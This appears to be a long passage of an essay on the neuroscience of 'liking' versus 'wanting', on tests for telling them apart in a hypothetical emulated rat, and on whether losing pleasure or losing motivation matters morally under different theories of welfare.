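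Researchers can also mistake slow learning for reduced liking. In one common test, people judge whether a cartoon face has a long or a short mouth, and correctly identifying one of the two earns a reward more often. Healthy people gradually start to favor that answer, and depressed people do so less. Sabherwal and colleagues read this weaker preference as a sign of reduced hedonic capacity. But a patient who enjoyed every reward and was slow to learn which answer earned a reward more often would get the same score.

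Havermans's criticism applies much less to ratings of a taste already in the mouth, because the person is judging an experience instead of predicting one. These ratings still measure felt pleasure, which may differ from the liking reaction. The sugar ratings from patients with depression or Parkinson's disease are therefore reasonable evidence that people often still feel pleasure from sweet tastes when effort is low.

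The human results partly support the separation of liking and wanting seen in animals. People with depression and people given dopamine blockers make less effort, while their reported pleasure from simple tastes usually doesn't fall. But most of this evidence combines an effort result from one group of people with a pleasure result from another, and rating scales could miss a small loss of pleasure. Only Korb and colleagues' experiment closely reproduces the difference between dopamine and opioids, and it needs replication. Ferreri and colleagues' result is a good reason to think dopamine may play a part in some kinds of felt pleasure.

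## Testing an emulated rat that stops working for sugar

Nobody has emulated a rat's brain. The closest thing is a computer model of a fruit fly's brain, which responds to simulated sugar with the first movement of feeding. This response doesn't measure liking, even though it looks like a taste reaction. The reasons it doesn't show what an emulated rat would have to contain before we could learn much about it from the tests used on living rats.

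### A simulated fly that reacts to sugar

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built their model from a connectome, a map of a brain's neurons and the synapses that connect them. It contains 127,400 neurons, which all follow the same simple rule. A neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts, moves up or down with input from other neurons, and drifts back to rest when the input stops. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and changes the input to each neuron it connects to:

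change in input = ± number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts

The sign is positive if the firing neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. An excitatory neuron with 40 synapses onto another adds 11 millivolts to that neuron's input, and this added voltage fades over several milliseconds.

The researchers made the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire and observed MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the fly's extendable mouthpart, the proboscis. When the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every simulation. When the researchers shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. They partly built in the response by choosing the value of 0.275 so that sugar would drive MN9 to about 80% of its maximum, but the shuffling shows that the response also depends on the fly's actual wiring.

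The researchers could check 164 predictions in living flies, and 91% were correct. Accuracy drops to 84% without one large set of neurons, most of which have no effect on MN9 and so were easy to predict.

The model therefore reproduces the path from taste to movement quite well. But a fly extends its proboscis to reach food, whereas a rat's tongue protrusions in the taste reactivity test come when the sugar is already in its mouth. The simulated movement also isn't specific to sweetness, because water-sensing neurons drive MN9 too. When sugar and water made MN9 fire equally fast, 250 of the 377 neurons that responded to sugar also responded to water.

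A more serious problem is that the simulated fly cannot be hungry or full. Rats' reactions to sugar are evidence of liking partly because hunger and past illness change them even when the sugar stays the same. *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* describes how living flies combine taste with their internal state, and Shiu and colleagues add that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and some of the neurons that receive their signals. A programmer could imitate this by making the sugar neurons fire faster. The simulated fly would then behave as if the sugar were stronger, but that is a change in sensation and not necessarily in liking.

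The model also cannot represent the loss of wanting that dopamine depletion causes in rats. It treats dopamine neurons as ordinary excitatory neurons, so one with 40 synapses adds 11 millivolts, the same as any other excitatory neuron with 40 synapses. Real dopamine also affects how strongly neurons respond to their other inputs and how connections change with experience. Shiu and colleagues warn that their method will poorly simulate circuits that rely heavily on such signals.

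### Flies with bodies and partial maps of mice

Several groups have since given simulated flies a body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company combined Shiu and colleagues' model with a virtual body that has 87 joints. The fly walks toward food, stops to groom off imaginary dust and then eats. The software passes signals between the brain and the body every 15 milliseconds.

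The emulated fly's eating is less informative than it looks, because the engineers count the fly as feeding when MN9 fires. They also set by hand how strongly brain activity affects the body, and used walking controllers trained to imitate real flies. If the fly stopped approaching sugar, one of those choices could easily be the cause. Eon Systems acknowledges the approximations and says the emulation largely lacks internal state, learning and hormonal changes.

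A virtual fly from the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia connects the brain to the body in more detail. According to 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, the researchers linked each of 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and also linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to neurons. When they prompted the virtual fly to turn, neurons that steer walking showed activity similar to that in living flies. This model is a better basis for testing movement, but the work covers walking, not reward.

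In September 2026, after the release of a larger map covering a male fly's whole central nervous system, hobbyists connected simulated fly brains to video games. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes one hobbyist who sent a pulse to two dopamine neurons whenever the fly took damage in the game *Doom*. Calling the pulse a punishment doesn't make it unpleasant, or even ensure that the simulated fly learns from it. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. He concluded that most lack a full loop from sensation to movement, and wrote that nobody has uploaded a fly.

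Emulations of mammals are much further off. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a map of wiring and activity in only a portion of the mouse visual cortex, which is not one of the regions that control taste reactions. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* compares 12 leading simulations of various nervous systems and finds that they represent connections well but that researchers have done little to validate their behavior. It identifies a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier. Simulations that approach the size of a human brain already exist, according to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, but they use simplified biophysics, and size alone would not give a simulated rat working dopamine or opioid signals.

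### A possible liking reaction in bumblebees

Research on living insects suggests what a simulated insect might need to reproduce. In July 2026, researchers in China and Australia reported that bumblebees keep extending and retracting their tongues after finishing a drop of sugar water. Because this movement cannot help a bee take in the drop, it resembles a rat's taste reaction more closely than proboscis extension does. After salty water, the bees shook their heads and wiped their mouths.

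Andrew Barron, who co-wrote the study, describes in *Bees ‘facial expressions’ may be a sign of their inner lives* (2026) how the team tested whether these reactions were fixed responses to sugar and salt. They briefly warmed bees to 40°C, which dehydrated them. The bees then drank the salty water and made the tongue movements that normally follow sugar.

The team also altered the bees' brain chemistry. Dopamine made them more responsive to sugar but did not strengthen the tongue movements. An endocannabinoid, from the family of signaling chemicals that includes anandamide, strengthened the movements without making the bees more responsive to sugar. Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Seem to ‘Lick Their Lips’ After Sweet Treats* reports that these bees were less motivated to consume sugar.

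The result comes from researchers outside Berridge's group and, if it holds up, is close to the double dissociation that is hard to produce in rats. However, the endocannabinoid may simply have made tongue movements last longer. Thirst alters water-sensing neurons in flies, so dehydration may also have changed how salty water tasted to the bees. Barron himself says the study does not conclusively show that bees feel liking.

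There is less evidence from fruit flies. *Immediate perception of a reward is distinct from the reward's long-term salience* suggests that one form of the sugar arabinose mainly engages liking in flies and its mirror image mainly engages wanting. But the flies' different behavior toward the two sugars is weaker evidence than a separate taste reaction would be. *Behavioral dissection of hunger states in Drosophila* describes it as unclear whether flies eat for pleasure at all, and argues that researchers need to look at more than how much flies eat.

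### What an emulated rat would need

The taste reactivity test would require at least a simulated mouth, with taste receptors and jaw, tongue and face muscles. It would also require the brainstem circuits that turn a taste into tongue protrusions or gapes. An emulation with only these parts would resemble a decerebrate rat, and its reactions could be only reflexes. For the reactions to be evidence about liking, the emulation would also need the forebrain structures that control them, including the ventral pallidum, and the pathways from those structures to the brainstem.

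The other tests depend on different parts of the emulation. A hunger test needs a simulated stomach and signals about the body's energy, and a learning test needs connections that change with experience. Aversion learning also needs a signal for illness. An effort test needs simulated limbs that make the brain register the effort of moving them, because if the limbs never tire, pressing a lever could seem easier than it is for a living rat.

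Engineers could also make an emulated rat pass a simple taste test whatever its forebrain was doing. They could train a controller on videos of real rats to stick out the tongue whenever sugar arrives, or adjust the brainstem until sugar produces the right number of tongue protrusions. The best evidence would come from reactions that nobody used to build or adjust the emulation, such as a change in the response to salt when the simulated body runs short of sodium.

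### An invented case

Suppose engineers have built an emulated rat with all these parts. It works for sugar pellets on the schedule that Randall and colleagues used, and it reliably completes ratio 10. After a software update, it stops after ratio 5. The numbers are invented, and the interpretations below are inferences from living rodents and people.

The engineers have a copy of the rat from before the update, so they can give both versions the same tests. They can also start each test from the same saved state, so that the rat doesn't carry fullness or learning from one test into the next. This is an advantage over experiments on living animals, although the copies may have welfare of their own.

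The updated rat still made 225 presses for 75 pellets, so it was neither completely paralysed nor completely uninterested in pellets. Partial paralysis or a partial loss of interest could still explain the fall.

**Motor output.** The engineers first check the lever. If it registered only every second press, the rat would be making 10 presses per pellet at ratio 5, so it would be stopping after about as much work as before. If the lever works, they time the presses. Slow presses throughout each run would suggest a fault in the limb or the circuits that move it, while normal runs separated by long pauses would resemble the behavior of rats on tetrabenazine. They then offer three pellets instead of one for each completed ratio. If the rat now reaches ratio 10, it can do the work, and the remaining explanations are faults in taste, hunger or learning, or a loss of liking, wanting or willingness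 to work. These explanations also remain possible if the rat fails, because low dopamine can slow movement too.

**Sweet detection.** Normal activity in the simulated taste nerve would show that the signal reaches the brain, but not that the brain can use it. The engineers therefore train the rat to press one lever after tasting sugar and another after tasting water, and reward either correct answer with the same small piece of chow. Suppose the old version recognized 1% sucrose and the new one needs 4%. The pellets are much sweeter than that, so the higher threshold alone would not explain the lower break point. But strong sugar might also taste weaker, so the engineers should check whether the rat can still tell 10% from 20%. If it fails, they can repeat the task with a light and a sound to see whether it has trouble with tastes or with the task. If it passes, the remaining explanations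 involve what happens after the rat recognizes the taste.

**Hunger.** An emulated rat is hungry only if the software calculates its bodily needs correctly and sends the resulting signals to the right neurons. If an error kept the simulated stomach from emptying, the rat would always be full. The engineers can read the stomach's contents directly, but they should also test the rat when one press earns a pellet. Living rats press much less when full, even at this low requirement, while dopamine depletion in the accumbens has little effect. If the emulated rat takes far fewer one-press pellets and also eats less free chow, its hunger signals are probably wrong. If both results are normal, the remaining possible causes are problems with learning, liking, wanting or effort.

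**Learning.** The engineers offer the rat two levers, one that gives a sugar pellet for a single press and one that gives nothing. If the rat chooses the first lever 48 times out of 50, it evidently knows which one brings sugar. The engineers then switch which lever gives the pellet. A rat that keeps choosing the first lever may remember well but be unable to learn, perhaps because its simulated connections no longer change. If the rat passes both parts, forgetting is a poor explanation for the lower break point. This leaves reduced liking, reduced wanting and a greater reluctance to work as possible explanations.

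**Free-access preference.** Suppose the old version eats 6 grams of pellets and 1 gram of chow when both are free. If the new version eats the same amounts, its appetite is normal and it still prefers pellets. It may mind work more, or it may like or want all food less by a similar proportion. If it eats 3 grams of each, pellets have lost value compared with chow, but the test cannot show whether the rat likes them less or only wants them less.

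**Effort choice.** The engineers leave free chow in the chamber while the rat can press for pellets. If it presses less and eats at least as much chow as before, it has shifted toward the easier food. As with the break point, the rat may value the pellets less, or pressing may have become harder for it.

The engineers can use Bailey and colleagues' task, in which the rat earns the same reward by pressing a lever repeatedly or holding it down, to separate a loss of wanting from an increase in the burden of work. Suppose the old version found 40 presses as acceptable as a ten-second hold. If the new version accepts only 20, pressing has become more burdensome compared with holding. If the figure is still 40, a loss of wanting becomes more likely, but both kinds of work may have become harder in proportion. The engineers could then play a sound that predicts sugar while pressing earns nothing.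 If the sound makes the old version press more but doesn't affect the new one, that would be good evidence of reduced wanting, as long as the new version still recognizes the sound. Neither test shows whether the rat still likes sugar.

**Taste reactions.** The engineers infuse two strengths of sucrose and one of quinine into the simulated mouth, and someone who does not know which version is which scores the movements. If the new version reacts normally, and more to the stronger sugar, it has probably not lost much of its liking for sugar, as long as its forebrain still controls the reactions. If its positive reactions to sugar fall but its reactions to quinine do not, reduced liking is the best explanation, because the rat has already passed the sweet-detection test. If both kinds of reaction weaken, the fault may be in the mouth or the brainstem. Gaping at sugar would suggest that the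 rat now dislikes it, because of either a forebrain fault or an aversion learned earlier.

**Aversion learning.** To check whether the forebrain can still change taste reactions, the engineers infuse a new sweet taste and then simulate illness. They use a new taste so that the rat doesn't learn to dislike its usual sugar. If the rat later gapes at the new taste, its forebrain can still make its reactions more negative. If it doesn't gape, the forebrain may be disconnected, or the illness signal or the learning may have failed. The engineers could test whether the forebrain can also make reactions more positive by depriving the simulated body of sodium and then infusing strong salt water.

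The table shows how the results might combine. Except where it mentions a fault, the rat has passed the first four tests.

| Food choices and work | Reactions to infused sugar | Change after aversion learning | Best reading | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow presses for every reward, normal preference | Normal | Normal | Fault in movement | Low dopamine may also be slowing the rat |
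| Less interest in weak sugar | Weaker to weak sugar, normal to strong | Normal with strong tastes | Fault in taste detection | Another cause for the low break point |
| Fewer one-press pellets and less chow | Normal or somewhat weaker | Normal | Error in hunger signals | A general loss of wanting |
| Cannot pick the sugar lever, normal preference for visible food | Normal | Normal or absent | Fault in memory or learning | Whether wanting has also fallen |
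| Fewer presses, normal preference and chow intake | Normal | Shift to gaping | Reduced wanting or greater reluctance to work, with liking largely intact | Which of the two, and a small loss of liking |
| Fewer presses, normal preference and chow intake | Normal | None | Reduced wanting or greater reluctance to work | Liking, because the reactions may be reflexes |
| Fewer presses, weaker preference for sugar | Fewer positive reactions, normal reactions to quinine | Shift to gaping | Reduced liking | Whether wanting fell separately or as a result |
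| Fewer presses, variable preference | Weak to both sugar and quinine | Weak or absent | Fault in the mouth or brainstem, or general dulling | Liking |
| Fewer presses, avoids sugar when it is free | Gaping replaces tongue protrusions | Little further change, because gaping is already frequent | Sugar has become unpleasant | Forebrain fault or earlier aversion |

Real results would often be less tidy, because one update can cause several faults. The order of the tests helps. If the engineers find that the rat cannot taste sugar properly, they should repair that fault and rerun the later tests before concluding anything about liking.

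### When the cause is a simulation error

Suppose the results match the fifth row, and the engineers find a mistake in the update. The software multiplies the effect of simulated dopamine by a number that should be 1, and the update changed it to 0.4. Neurons that receive dopamine signals, including those in the accumbens, now get only 40% of the usual effect. The dopamine neurons themselves still fire normally, so a check of their activity would not reveal the problem.

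This rat should behave much like a living rat on a low dose of haloperidol or tetrabenazine. The error could make the rat value a pellet less, weigh the effort of a lever press more heavily, or both.

Engineers could make this kind of error even if their code had no bugs. A connectome shows where synapses are, but dopamine also spreads beyond them, and its effect depends on receptors that the wiring alone doesn't show. Engineers who treated dopamine neurons as ordinary excitatory neurons, as in the fly model, might copy every connection correctly and still build a rat with low motivation.

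The engineers can test the explanation by loading a saved copy of the updated rat, setting the number back to 1 and changing nothing else. If the copy completes ratio 10 again, the error caused the fall. Setting the number above 1 would be a weaker test, since extra dopamine makes even healthy mice work harder. A successful repair wouldn't show whether the rat had wanted sugar less or minded the work more.

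If the emulated rat can feel anything, its welfare depends on what is happening in its simulated brain, even if a bug caused its low motivation. The cause of a condition does not determine what the condition is like. Berridge and Robinson's rats lost their dopamine because of a toxin, and people with Parkinson's disease lose theirs because neurons die. Knowing the cause alone is not enough to tell whether the rats or the patients still enjoy food.

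Where a programming error occurs matters more than the fact that it is an error. If the lever fails to register every second press, the rat has to press more for its food, but its brain is unchanged. Weakened dopamine signaling changes the process that makes the rat seek food. Both errors give a recorded break point of 5. An accurate emulation could also have weak dopamine signaling, if the engineers had copied a living rat whose dopamine was already low.

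## Whether loss of pleasure or loss of motivation matters morally

The emulated rat whose simulated dopamine works at 40% strength probably still likes sugar but does less to get it. Its keepers know what has changed, but whether the change is bad for the rat depends on what makes a life go well or badly for the one living it, and philosophers disagree about that.

Hedonists think only felt pleasure and suffering are good or bad for an individual in themselves. Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that the individual gets what it desires. Objective-list theorists think certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for an individual whether or not it wants or enjoys them. On agency-based views, having goals and acting on them is what counts.

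### Four rats and four theories

The four hypothetical emulated rats below differ only in whether they have kept liking and wanting. We assume that they are conscious, that their liking reactions come with felt pleasure, and that none is in pain, though taste tests cannot establish any of this. Each verdict compares a rat with the healthy one in the first row.

| Liking | Wanting | Hedonism | Desire theories | Objective-list theories | Agency-based views |
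|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | No loss | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Kept | Lost | Misses pleasures it does not seek, unless someone brings them | Fewer desires to satisfy and fewer to frustrate, so the verdict depends on the version | Misses goods that it has to seek, such as company or play | A loss in itself |
| Lost | Kept | Gets no pleasure from rewards, however many it earns | No loss if it gets what it wants, unless it wants the pleasure itself | Loses pleasure but may keep other goods | Little loss, unless the wanting becomes compulsive |
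| Lost | Lost | Gets no pleasure from rewards, but makes less fruitless effort | Much the same as losing wanting alone | Loses pleasure and the goods it has to seek | A loss in itself |

A hedonist judges each loss by how much pleasure it removes. Suppose a healthy rat earns 100 pellets a day and gets one unit of pleasure from each. A rat that has lost some of its wanting but none of its liking might earn only 40, and so miss 60 units. If its keepers put the other 60 pellets in its mouth, it would miss no pleasure. A rat that has lost only its liking still earns all 100 pellets but gets no pleasure from them, and extra pellets would not help.

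The hand-fed rat may still be missing something if looking forward to food is itself pleasant. *The Two Facets of Pleasure* (Sizer, 2013) argues that pleasure comes from wanting and liking working together. Defining pleasure as wanting alone would count an addict's unquenchable craving as intense pleasure, while defining it as liking alone would leave out the enjoyment of pursuing something, which the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp described as "excited, euphoric anticipation". On Sizer's account, a rat that has lost its wanting has lost part of its pleasure, even if it is well fed. But people do not always feel their wanting. The cocaine users, for example, pressed a button they called worthless. A hedonist therefore cannot assume that every loss of wanting reduces pleasure.

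Desire theorists disagree about whether losing wanting reduces welfare. Suppose a healthy rat satisfies 90 of its 100 desires in a day, while an apathetic rat satisfies 18 of its 20. If each satisfied desire adds one unit of welfare and each frustrated desire subtracts one, the healthy rat scores 80 and the apathetic rat 16. But a desire theorist could also hold that frustration is bad and that satisfaction adds nothing beyond preventing it. The scores are then −10 and −2, so the apathetic rat is better off.

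### Parfit's addiction case

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a case that tests the first way of counting. He imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug, after which the person wakes every morning with a very strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but becomes very painful if it goes unsatisfied for an hour. Parfit promises a lifetime's supply, so the person will never have to wait that long. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful either, and the person's life otherwise goes on as before.

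Over 40 years, the addict satisfies about 14,600 strong desires that they would not otherwise have had. If each satisfied desire adds to a person's welfare, the addiction has made this person much better off. Parfit thought it much more plausible that the person is no better off, and most readers probably agree. He also thought that one need not be a hedonist to hold this view.

The case is close to wanting without liking, since the addict wants the injections but gets no pleasure from them. If creating and satisfying desires does not by itself improve a life, then an apathetic rat that still likes sugar but no longer seeks it is not worse off merely because it satisfies fewer desires. It may still be worse off because, unlike the addict's injections, the sugar would have given it pleasure.

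Parfit suggested that desire theorists give priority to global desires, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. Most people would prefer not to become addicts, even with a guaranteed supply of the drug, so on this version the injections do not benefit them. This version also explains why apathy can be bad for a person. Klein's depressed patients, who complained of having no desire for things they could still enjoy, evidently wanted to want them. A rat presumably has no desires about its life as a whole, so we cannot use a theory based only on global desires to judge whether apathy is bad for it.

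A person who loses incentive salience may keep their considered desires. For example, a student may still want to finish a degree but feel no urge to work on it. The student has the same desires as before, but they are now harder to satisfy, so even a desire theorist who counts only frustrations should think the student is worse off. An emulated human could be in this condition. The idea that apathy prevents frustration is more plausible for an emulated rat, which probably has few or no considered desires.

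### Apathy as a loss in itself

According to objective-list theories, apathy can be bad for a rat even if the rat doesn't mind it. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers cites Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that can produce any experience. Two people could have the same experiences even though one has real friends and the other is deceived by the machine. Many people think the first has the better life, which suggests that felt pleasure is not the only thing that matters.

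What belongs on a rat's list is less clear, but exploration, play and the company of other rats are plausible candidates. If they belong there, hand-feeding an apathetic rat replaces the sugar it fails to earn but not the other things it has stopped doing.

An agency theorist objects more directly to the loss of wanting. Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, discusses Jonathan Birch's proposal that an autonomous rational being has morally significant interests if it can reflect on its goals and endorse them, even if it feels no joy at success or frustration at failure. This standard fits people much better than rats, so an agency theorist who wants to include rats has to accept a weaker one, perhaps just that the animal pursues things on its own initiative. Delon, in *Agential value*, goes further in one respect and argues that things can be good or bad for a being that has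 no feelings at all.

If the standard is too weak, any urge will meet it. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, though he has no interest in news or music and gets no pleasure from it. Chalmers, replying to Declan Smithies, thinks this man has at least some reason to turn on the radios, if not a very good one. Smithies thinks he has none. A rat that works as hard as ever for sugar it no longer likes resembles this man, and its activity may have little value. The crack cocaine users who searched the floor for granules they knew were not cocaine are a clearer case, because they wanted something against their own judgment. An agency theorist can therefore treat lost wanting as a loss without holding that more wanting is always better.

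### Heathwood's reduction of pleasure to desire

The table distinguishes pleasure from desire. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, argued that facts about sensory pleasure, such as the pleasure of a taste or a massage, are facts about desire. If this is right, a rat cannot enjoy the taste of sugar without desiring it. But the rats that lost nearly all their dopamine seemed to enjoy the taste without desiring it.

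Heathwood's final definition is that a sensation is a pleasure at a given time if and only if the individual having it desires, at that time and for its own sake, that this very sensation be occurring. The desire must be for the sensation's own sake because someone cleaning a wound with alcohol may want to feel the sting as a sign that the alcohol is working, and the sting is still painful. The desire must also occur at the same time as the sensation. A man might long for the taste of a sugary cereal he loved as a child, then buy a box and find it horribly sweet. He wanted the taste for its own sake, but only before he had it.

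He gives two main reasons for accepting this. First, the warmth of the sun, the taste of beer and the pressure of a massage do not seem to share any one feeling, but people who enjoy these sensations want to be having them. Second, the theory explains why pleasantness and unpleasantness are opposites, since a pleasant sensation is one that the individual wants to be occurring and an unpleasant sensation is one that it wants not to be occurring.

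The objection from neuroscience is that wanting and liking can change separately. If desire is wanting and pleasure is liking, pleasure cannot consist in desire.

The experiments do not refute Heathwood's theory. Animals that want sugar more without liking it more are not a problem for it, because the man with the cereal already shows that people can want a taste and then not enjoy it. The dopamine-depleted rats are also compatible with the theory, because Heathwood does not mean incentive salience by "desire". Incentive salience usually acts before the reward arrives, whereas the desire he has in mind is favoring a sensation that is already occurring, which he compares to a mental "thumbs up". A rat could feel no pull toward a bowl of sugar and still favor the taste once the sugar is in its mouth.

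They are a greater threat to Richard Brandt's version, which Heathwood rejects. Brandt proposed that a pleasant experience is one that makes a person want it to continue. An experimenter could test this by letting a dopamine-depleted rat keep sugar flowing into its mouth by making a very small movement. If the rat reacted with tongue protrusions but did nothing to prolong the taste, that would count against Brandt's proposal, unless the rat was unable to start the movement.

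Heathwood's reply means that experiments on rats can hardly support his theory, though the theory could still be true. He notes that people readily explain why a rat ran to a trap by its desire for the cheese, but running to a trap is evidence of wanting. If the desire that constitutes pleasure is something else, researchers need other evidence that the rat has it, and the obvious candidate is a liking reaction such as tongue protrusion. The same reaction would then be evidence for both the pleasure and the desire that is supposed to explain it. Sizer makes a related point about theories that explain pleasure by an attitude. She argues that if the attitude has to be simple enough for a mouse to have, it becomes hard to distinguish from just feeling good.

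Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, thinks such theories reverse the order of explanation. On his account, desire depends on pleasure. When an animal considers an outcome, its brain responds with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, and this response makes the outcome attractive or repellent. He also finds it unclear what it could mean to desire something you know you already have. Heathwood answers this kind of objection with the example of a man who leaves his dirty car out in the rain to save the cost of a wash. When a neighbor suggests he would rather have it in the garage, he says he wants it right where it is. That seems a perfectly good use of "want", so the second objection is weak. The first is stronger, since most people would say they want a pleasant taste because it is pleasant, and Heathwood accepts that his theory goes against this intuition.

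Some neuroscientists would not say that the experiments separate desire from pleasure. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* calls the dissociation "apparent" and treats incentive salience as a learned tendency to approach rewards. In its theory, a single specification of what counts as a reward produces both the motivation to seek the reward and the emotion on receiving it. If incentive salience is only a learned tendency, Heathwood has even less reason to regard it as desire.

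Heathwood's theory changes the verdicts in the table. A rat that has lost only incentive salience still has a desire satisfied whenever it tastes sugar, so hedonists and desire theorists could both recommend feeding it by hand. A rat that has lost its liking no longer favors the taste, so it has lost a desire as well as a pleasure, even if it still works hard for sugar. On this theory, consummatory anhedonia may be the condition that should most worry philosophers concerned with lost desire.

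### Absent pleasure and present suffering

A rat that gets no pleasure from sugar is not necessarily suffering. On a hedonist's scale, a sip of sugar might score +5 for a healthy rat, 0 for a rat that no longer likes it and −5 for a rat that finds it disgusting, as rats with damage to the ventral pallidum do. The second rat has lost a pleasure, but only the third is in a bad state when it drinks. Someone who thinks preventing suffering is more urgent than providing pleasure should be much more concerned about the third rat than the second.

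People with anhedonia often suffer, but their suffering must come from something other than the missing pleasure itself. They may feel low, worry about what is wrong with them or miss the life they had. A rat is unlikely to grieve over no longer enjoying sugar. It could still be distressed in other ways, and a fault that affects reward circuits could also affect circuits for pain or fear.

Lost liking and lost wanting also carry different risks. A rat that still wants sugar but never enjoys it may keep working for it without relief, and Sizer calls a state of unquenchable wanting "wretched". A rat that has lost wanting avoids this but may fail to look after itself. Berridge and Robinson's rats would have starved beside their food. The experiments don't rule out that these rats felt hungry, and an emulated rat might also feel hungry without being moved to eat.

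Heathwood points out that many sensations are unpleasant without being painful, and imagines a torturer who is careful never to cause pain. She puts her victims in itchy sweaters and won't let them scratch, gives them rotten food that makes them nauseous, and holds their heads underwater until they are desperate to breathe. Her conduct is obviously wrong, so unpleasantness in general must be what matters morally. An emulation could be hungry, nauseous or short of simulated breath without any signs of pain, and keepers who looked only for pain would miss these states.

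### What animals will work for

Scientists who study farm and laboratory animals face a practical version of the same question, because they have to decide which conditions matter to an animal that cannot tell them. The zoologist Marian Stamp Dawkins proposed using methods from economics. In *From an Animal's Point of View* (1990), she argued that how much an animal will work or give up to get something shows how much it matters to the animal. For example, litter is probably important to a hen if she keeps pushing through a heavier and heavier door to reach it, and probably unimportant if she gives up as soon as the door gets slightly heavier.

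This method measures wanting. In a healthy animal, wanting is usually a reasonable guide to liking, but it can mislead the experimenter when the animal has anhedonia. Berridge and Robinson's rats would do nothing to get food that they liked and needed to survive. An animal with abnormally strong wanting might work hard for something that gives it little pleasure. And if Salamone is right that low dopamine makes work more of a burden to an animal, it could work less for food that matters to it as much as ever.

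Comparing how hard the same animal works for several things reduces the problem. If apathy halves the effort a hen will make for each of food, litter and a nest box, her ranking stays the same, and her keepers can still learn which to provide first. But her reduced effort does not show that she would be content without any of them.

In *The Science of Animal Welfare* (2021), Dawkins defines good welfare as being healthy and having what one wants, partly so that researchers can study welfare without first deciding whether animals are conscious. An animal that wants nothing would meet the second condition. The health condition still excludes the worst case, a rat that starves because it doesn't want food. But an emulated rat may have no body that can starve, or its keepers may feed it automatically, and then the definition would count it as having good welfare even if it were completely apathetic.

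Others define welfare by what the animal feels. *A concept of welfare based on reward evaluating mechanisms in the brain* (2001) defines it as the balance between positive experiences, such as reward and satisfaction, and negative ones, such as stress. But it proposes anticipatory behavior, what an animal does when it expects a reward, as the indicator of welfare. This is again closer to wanting than to liking. A rat with low dopamine might show little anticipation and still enjoy the reward, so the indicator could make its welfare look worse than it is under the paper's own definition.

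*Wanting, liking and welfare* (Gygax, 2017) applies the distinction to animal welfare and considers what affective states contribute to the control of behavior in vertebrates. If wanting and liking are both affective states, neither can simply stand in for the other. A welfare scientist would need to find out whether an animal gets what it wants and whether it also likes it. Researchers can use the effort test to answer only the first question, and few farms or laboratories could run taste reactivity tests to answer the second.

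### Beings with goals but no feelings

A rat could in principle lose all felt pleasure and pain while remaining conscious and active. Whether it would still matter morally at all is a separate question from how well its life is going. Chalmers explores the first question with philosophical Vulcans, named after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. These conscious beings perceive, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They may still want to advance science or help their families because they judge these goals important.

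Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan, a being that cannot feel anything good or bad, to save an hour's drive. He also thinks one should not kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human. He would not choose to become a Vulcan, whose experience he considers greatly impoverished, but he concludes that such a being can matter about as much as a human.

Chalmers supports this intuition with an argument about people whose pleasures and pains are extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is hard to see why going from almost no feeling to none would make an enormous difference to how much they matter. If they matter less, then existing people with a narrow emotional range also matter less than others, which he finds monstrous. The second half is convincing, and it applies to people with anhedonia. The first half is weaker, because a critic could say that things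 matter to someone only if they can feel at all, in which case the step from almost nothing to nothing is the important one.

Chalmers also cites Berridge's distinction as evidence that motivation does not require feeling. The experiments support him only in part, because none has produced an animal that still pursues its goals normally after losing all capacity for pleasure and pain. Incentive salience also differs from a Vulcan's motivation, which comes from judgments about what is important. An emulated rat with wanting but no feeling probably could not make such judgments, so it would not be a Vulcan.

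Chalmers discusses a compromise suggested by the philosopher Luke Roelofs, in which a being has moral status if it has conscious states that motivate it, even if they are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Vulcans would qualify, as would a rat that had lost all pleasure and pain but still consciously wanted sugar. If the rat's wanting were entirely unconscious, it would not qualify on that basis. Chalmers considers this view much better than requiring feelings, but he worries that it excludes beings that only think. He imagines a mind with a rich conscious life of mathematics and philosophy but no motivation to act, and believes killing it would be seriously wrong.

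Shepherd describes the opposite reaction from David DeGrazia, who imagined angels who do what is right but feel nothing when they succeed or fail. DeGrazia concluded that they have nothing at stake, because they do not care emotionally about their own aims. Shepherd finds both this and Chalmers's judgment somewhat compelling. He also notes that a being without consciousness could have goals and think in sophisticated ways. If those features make Vulcans matter, consciousness may not be necessary for moral concern.

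François Kammerer reaches a similar position by a different argument in *Ethics Without Sentience* (2022). He argues that if the mind is entirely physical, conscious experience probably does not have the special moral importance people give it, and ethics should stop depending on it. If he is right, showing that an emulated rat feels nothing would not be enough to dismiss it. We would still need another account of what is good or bad for the rat, based on desires, objective goods or agency.

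These disagreements make the moral status of a rat without feelings very uncertain. The rat with weakened dopamine is a less extreme case. If it is conscious, it may well feel pleasure and pain, in which case nearly everyone in this debate would agree that it matters morally.

### What the keepers should do

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, describes the moral status of animal emulations as uncertain. He proposes judging their treatment by analogy with living animals, on the assumption that an emulation may have any mental property the original animal has. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes his example of an emulated mouse. He writes that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, the same cruel impulse is present in pinching the simulated one.

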